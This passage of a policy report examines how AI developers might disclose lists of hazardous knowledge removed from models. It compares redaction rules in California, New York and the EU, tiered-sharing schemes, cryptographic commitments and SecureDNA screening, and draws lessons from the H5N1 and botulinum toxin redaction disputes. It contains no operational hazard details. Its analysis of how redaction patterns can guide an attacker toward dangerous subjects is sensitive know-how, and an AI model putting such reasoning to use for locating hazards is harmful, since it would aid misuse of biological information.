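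This duty is much weaker than a Vaughn index because it applies only to text that the developer wrote into a required document and then redacted. A developer that never puts its removal list in the framework has no redaction to explain. The redaction rule also doesn't give outsiders a right to see the original text.

Another part of SB 53 may matter more. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This could apply to a developer that claimed to have removed knowledge from a model when it knew the removal had failed. A vague claim would again be safer, because it would be hard to prove false.

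The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so many filtered models fall outside it. For example, one of O'Brien and colleagues' models has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By a common estimate of six operations per weight for each token, its training took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/4,000 of the threshold.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's redaction rule almost word for word, but it also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the subjects in their frameworks. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill allowed redactions for public safety only as far as the developer could "reasonably predict such risks". The final version drops that limit but adds a duty to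 describe and justify each redaction.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The regulator, the EU's AI Office, receives fuller reports than the public does.

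| Text | What it provides about omissions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows; keep the original for five years | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Leave sensitive material out of the public summary; report more fully to the AI Office | In use by companies that signed it |
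| STREAM | Show sensitive details to an independent third party, who adds a statement to the report | Voluntary standard |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California may soon go further. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers still write most of the required disclosures themselves. One new state law creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on placing auditors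 inside companies. His office announced the next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

In December 2025, however, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Moses says a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. The state rules on redaction could therefore become stricter or disappear.

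### Whether describing a redaction points to the hazard

An overly specific description of a redaction can point to a hazard. "Redacted for public safety" reveals very little, but "Redacted because it names a technique in virology that we removed" reveals the field and shows that a single technique was worth hiding. The position of a redaction can reveal as much as its wording, for instance when the only black bar in a long document is under the heading "Virology".

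Even the reason for a redaction helps readers tell redactions apart. Suppose a developer makes 40 redactions in a framework and attributes 36 to trade secrets and four to public safety. A reader looking for hazards can ignore the 36. He still can't read the other four, but he knows which ones to compare with later versions of the document or with what other developers publish.

California and New York deal with this by letting developers describe a redaction in less detail when a fuller description would defeat its purpose. That is sensible, but the developer is the first to judge how much detail to leave out. A cautious developer and one hiding something embarrassing could both write only "public safety". The EU code is less likely to point to a hazard because it lets signatories leave material out of their summaries, but readers may then not know that anything is missing.

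McCaslin and colleagues offer a more practical approach for test questions. Their sample redaction blacks out the pathogen and the methods but shows the type of task, the number of missing steps and their approximate length. Readers can judge how hard the question is without learning how to answer it. If even that would reveal too much, a third party can read the original and state publicly what it found.

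A removal list consists mostly of names, so withholding them removes most of its content. A developer could still state how many entries it withheld in each broad field and give the same explanation for every one. If the wording were identical for the mildest and most dangerous entries, it would not help an attacker choose which to pursue.

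## Disclosing different amounts to different readers

A tester needs the list of removed knowledge to check the removal, but a public list also reaches attackers, who should not have it. Graded disclosure avoids this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. It works only if somebody can tell the readers apart and deliver the private part to the right ones. Two disputes in biology show how badly this can fail when nobody has arranged it beforehand.

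### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum issued reporting tiers that sort information about biological safety tests by who should see it. It advises developers to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

| Tier | Readers | Always in this tier | May move, depending on the results |
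|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of methods, participants, limitations, full methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers, third-party go-betweens | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of results, techniques for strengthening a model before a test |
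| Private | The developer and others responsible for the model's safety, sometimes including government agencies | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

For eight of the 18 items, the range of readers who see them can change with the circumstances. For instance, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test found a weakness that could greatly increase the danger. The developer can share information about a weakness with more readers once it has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

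If a developer decides what to disclose based on its test results, its omissions can reveal those results. For example, if it includes an example task in nine reports and leaves it out of the tenth, readers will suspect that the tenth test found something dangerous. The developer could avoid this by deciding what to publish before running the test, although it would then have to withhold some harmless results too.

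Under the tiers, developers may name an excluded field such as virology but should keep the training data itself private. A list of removed subjects falls between these extremes and is not assigned to any tier. It most resembles a full threat model, which also shows what experts fear, so it would probably go to trusted networks.

The forum's members are the AI developers whose tests the tiers cover. It presents the tiers as their preliminary thinking, developed in discussion with experts. Its reasons for keeping training data private include "proprietary concerns", misuse and attention hazards, and an outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular case. The forum admits that many experts wanted developers to publish how they strengthen models for testing, but it left this out of the public tier because there was not enough consensus.

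*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for the research organisation RAND to grade whole projects. Researchers score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into one of four recommendations: publish, publish without the hazardous details, share the results only with selected readers, or don't do the research. A project that scored 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would be published without its methods or sensitive data.

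Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid can treat a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance alike, although the second is a hundred times as large. This matters for removal lists because the worry is an unlikely event with terrible consequences.

### What each arrangement proves, and to whom

The simplest restriction is to require registration, as with WMDP's biology forget set, but this does little to establish who readers are if they can use false names. Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying who accesses information as one option between openness and secrecy.

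A developer can also show the full list to an outside auditor or a government institute, which then states publicly what it found. McCaslin and colleagues let developers use such statements whenever they reasonably believe disclosure would not be in the public interest. The public can't check the list and has to trust the auditor, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the RAND procedure, an independent board can advise on difficult cases, but the organisation's leaders decide when to convene it and whether to follow its advice.

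An organization can publish totals without revealing the subjects, as the US Patent Office does with its counts of secrecy orders. This doesn't require trusting any reader, but nobody can use the totals to judge an individual decision.

To make a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the list's contents without revealing them, the developer computes

c = H(r, L)

where L is the removal list, r is a long random number and H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code. Nobody has a practical way to work back from the code to the text, or to find a second text with the same code. The developer publishes c and keeps r and L. When it later shows them to an auditor, the auditor runs the same procedure and compares the result with c. If the developer has changed one word of the list, the codes will not match.

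The random number r stops people from identifying the removed subjects by guessing. Suppose a developer published a separate code for each of 20 removed subjects and computed the codes without r. An attacker could compute the codes for 10,000 candidate subjects in less than a second and see which 20 matched.

A commitment proves that the list existed in this form when the developer published the code, but not that the list is complete or that the developer removed anything on it. A dishonest developer could commit to a dozen lists and later reveal the most flattering one, so developers should publish only one commitment for each model, in a place where everyone can see that there is only one.

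### Screening DNA orders against a list nobody can read

The SecureDNA project argues that existing screening of DNA orders relies on a public database of hazards, so adding a newly discovered threat would give potential adversaries a blueprint.

Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe an alternative that keeps both the orders and the list private. Software at the DNA company cuts each order into short pieces and turns each piece into a code, using a secret key that the company never sees. The database holds codes made in the same way from hazardous sequences. If a code from the order matches one of these, the company learns that the order needs attention. The database's operator can read neither the order nor the list.

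Several servers each hold part of the key. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can do the computation together. If an intruder had an independent 5% chance of breaking into each server before the next key change, the chance of breaking into three or more would be only about 0.1%. The servers also limit how many codes they will help compute, so nobody can test every possible sequence.

The system proves different things to different people:

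- The DNA company receives a signed and dated statement that it screened an order against a particular version of the list, which it could show to a regulator.
- A laboratory with permission to work on a listed organism can get a certificate from its biosafety officer, so that the system lets its orders through.
- Security researchers can examine most of the software, because only the code that generates the database is secret. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* is one such outside examination.

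Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, and found no random false alarms. Every hazard in the database was already public at the time, so the trial showed that the screening worked but could not test whether a hidden list would stay secret.

An AI developer might copy the idea by letting scientists ask whether it had removed a certain subject. In the library with 20 banned books among 10,000, a reader allowed 50 questions a year would have about a 10% chance of finding a banned book. But someone with 200 false identities could ask about every book, so the developer would have to check who was asking. Subjects are also harder to match than DNA, because people can describe the same subject in many ways. The method would suit a list of removed documents better, since each document can have an exact identifier.

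### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Both teams had produced altered viruses that could spread between mammals.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to review the papers. The board unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The health department passed the advice on, and the researchers and journals agreed to follow it, but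 *Science* asked for a written plan to give the missing details to responsible scientists who requested them (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*).

The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reproduces the US government's public notice of 20 December 2011. In it, the government disclosed that laboratory experiments had made the virus spread more easily between mammals, and that its potential to do so was greater than scientists had believed. Knowing that this was possible could help a capable attacker even without the method. But the board could hardly have kept it quiet, because Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta that September.

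The notice also promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the details, but nobody managed to build one. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, including the researchers, in Geneva. They could not find a practical way to decide who should have access, deliver the details securely and keep them confidential. Some also pointed out that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers.

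The board reconsidered in March, after the researchers revised their papers and supplied more information. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous natural strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse and that its benefits would come slowly.

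Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason for the reversal. He said there was no good international system for sending the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the director of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary accepted the board's new advice on 20 April. Both papers appeared that year.

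Redaction was never tried, so we don't know whether it would have made anyone safer. The dispute does show that experts can agree on what to hide and still fail because nobody is in place to manage the withheld material. Both the majority and the minority of the board called for a proper system for sharing sensitive findings.

### The botulinum toxin

In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of a form of botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health believed it was the first new type in more than 40 years. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the team itself proposed leaving out the sequence, and the editors of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed.

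The papers publicly reported that the toxin existed and that no available antitoxin could neutralise it. The second claim was probably more interesting to an attacker, but it was wrong. Fouchier told Branswell that the team could have delayed publication until an antitoxin existed. The editors thought that other scientists needed to know promptly, and planned to add the sequence once there was a treatment.

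In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013), Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues praised the decision but asked who would count as a responsible scientist, how such people would get the data and when the secrecy would end. The editors had expected the team to share its data with reputable scientists, but in practice Arnon controlled access. NPR reported in *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked him in 2011 for the strain that made the toxin and received it in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Germany, asked for the sequence and said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

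For a while the public did not know who had decided to withhold the sequence. The California department told reporters that federal agencies had asked for the omission, but later admitted that this was untrue. Korch (2014) wrote for the federal health department, in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, that the government had neither approved the papers nor recommended withholding the sequence.

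Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014. They knew from early work at the CDC that an existing antitoxin seemed to neutralise the toxin. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin published confirmation in June 2015. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, thought the original team's caution was responsible but objected to withholding the sequence from everyone. As CIDRAP reported, he thought researchers could have shared it under confidentiality agreements. He suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that the secrecy expire on a set date, to prevent abuse by rivals.

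### One removal described at five levels

In both disputes, the public version was ready before anyone had a working way to deliver the rest. An AI developer can plan the public version and the delivery of the rest together. Suppose science contains 10,000 items of specialist knowledge, including 1,000 in virology. A developer tries to remove 20 items from two virology subjects that together contain 100, but fails to remove four. The auditor in the table sees only what the developer publishes and has time to test 50 items. The attacker wants any one of the 20 and has to study an item to recognise it as dangerous.

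| What the developer publishes | The public | A scientist | An auditor's chance of finding a failure | Items an attacker studies, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Some data was excluded" | Learns that the developer did something | Cannot tell which answers to distrust | 2% | 476 |
| 2. The field: virology | Can ask why the developer chose virology | Knows to check answers on virology | 19% | 48 |
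| 3. The field, the number of items, and scores for virology as a whole before and after | Can see the size of the removal and its overall effect | Knows how much ordinary virology the model lost | 19%, and can try to reproduce the scores | 48 |
| 4. The two subjects as well | Can object that a subject matters for medicine | Knows whether the removal affects their speciality | 94% | 5 |
| 5. The full item list | Can object to any item | Knows exactly what the developer targeted | 100% | 1 |

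Going from the second level to the third helps honest readers without shortening the attacker's search. Going from the third to the fourth makes the auditor far more likely to find a failure, but it also makes the attacker's search ten times shorter. If everyone reads the same document, the developer can't help the auditor in this way without also helping the attacker.

The developer can publish the third level and give the auditor the full list in confidence. The auditor's chance then rises to 100%, while the attacker still has 48 items to study. A scientist working on one of the two subjects could apply for a private answer about it. The public still could not object to a particular item.

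These figures assume the attacker has no other guide, such as a government's public control list. When in doubt, a developer can disclose less detail at first and add more later.

### Leaks, outsiders and large firms

Information shared only with trusted readers still leaks. An expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted said it is very difficult to control information after giving it to a government, even on a need-to-know basis. If each person who holds a list has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak within five years is about 40% with ten holders and over 99% with 100.

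A developer could reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the trusted circle small. It could also give each of ten auditors two of the 20 items, so that one leak would expose only a tenth of the list, but then no auditor could judge the whole. A leaked secret may attract far more attention than a table in a technical report, as Morland's theory did after the lawsuit over the hydrogen bomb article. Even if the list leaks, restricting it delays its exposure, though the delay is valuable mainly if defenders use the time.

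Trusted circles also exclude people who should be in them. Rummel was an established researcher on the toxin, but his laboratory still could not get the sequence. In the bird flu case, the NSABB majority worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information that could protect public health, and would cooperate less. Keim's neutral third party would solve part of this problem by taking decisions about access away from rival scientists. Whoever decides could publish the criteria and give reasons for each refusal.

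SecureDNA leaves the decision to biosafety officers, who already know what their laboratories have permission to study. People who test AI models have no obvious equivalent, and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them.

Large firms have an advantage because they help decide who belongs to the trusted group. The Frontier Model Forum includes other AI developers in its trusted networks and names itself as a possible channel for sharing private test data. A new company outside the forum might have to build its own tests, and its models might look less safe because it had tested them less well. Public proxies reduce this disadvantage because anyone can build on them, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the proxies in WMDP.

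A government institute could hold the private tests and run them on any developer's model. Small companies would get the results without joining an industry body, and no company could train its model on the questions. But the institute would need enough staff to serve every developer, and a small company might wait longer than a large one whose next model was more urgent to test.
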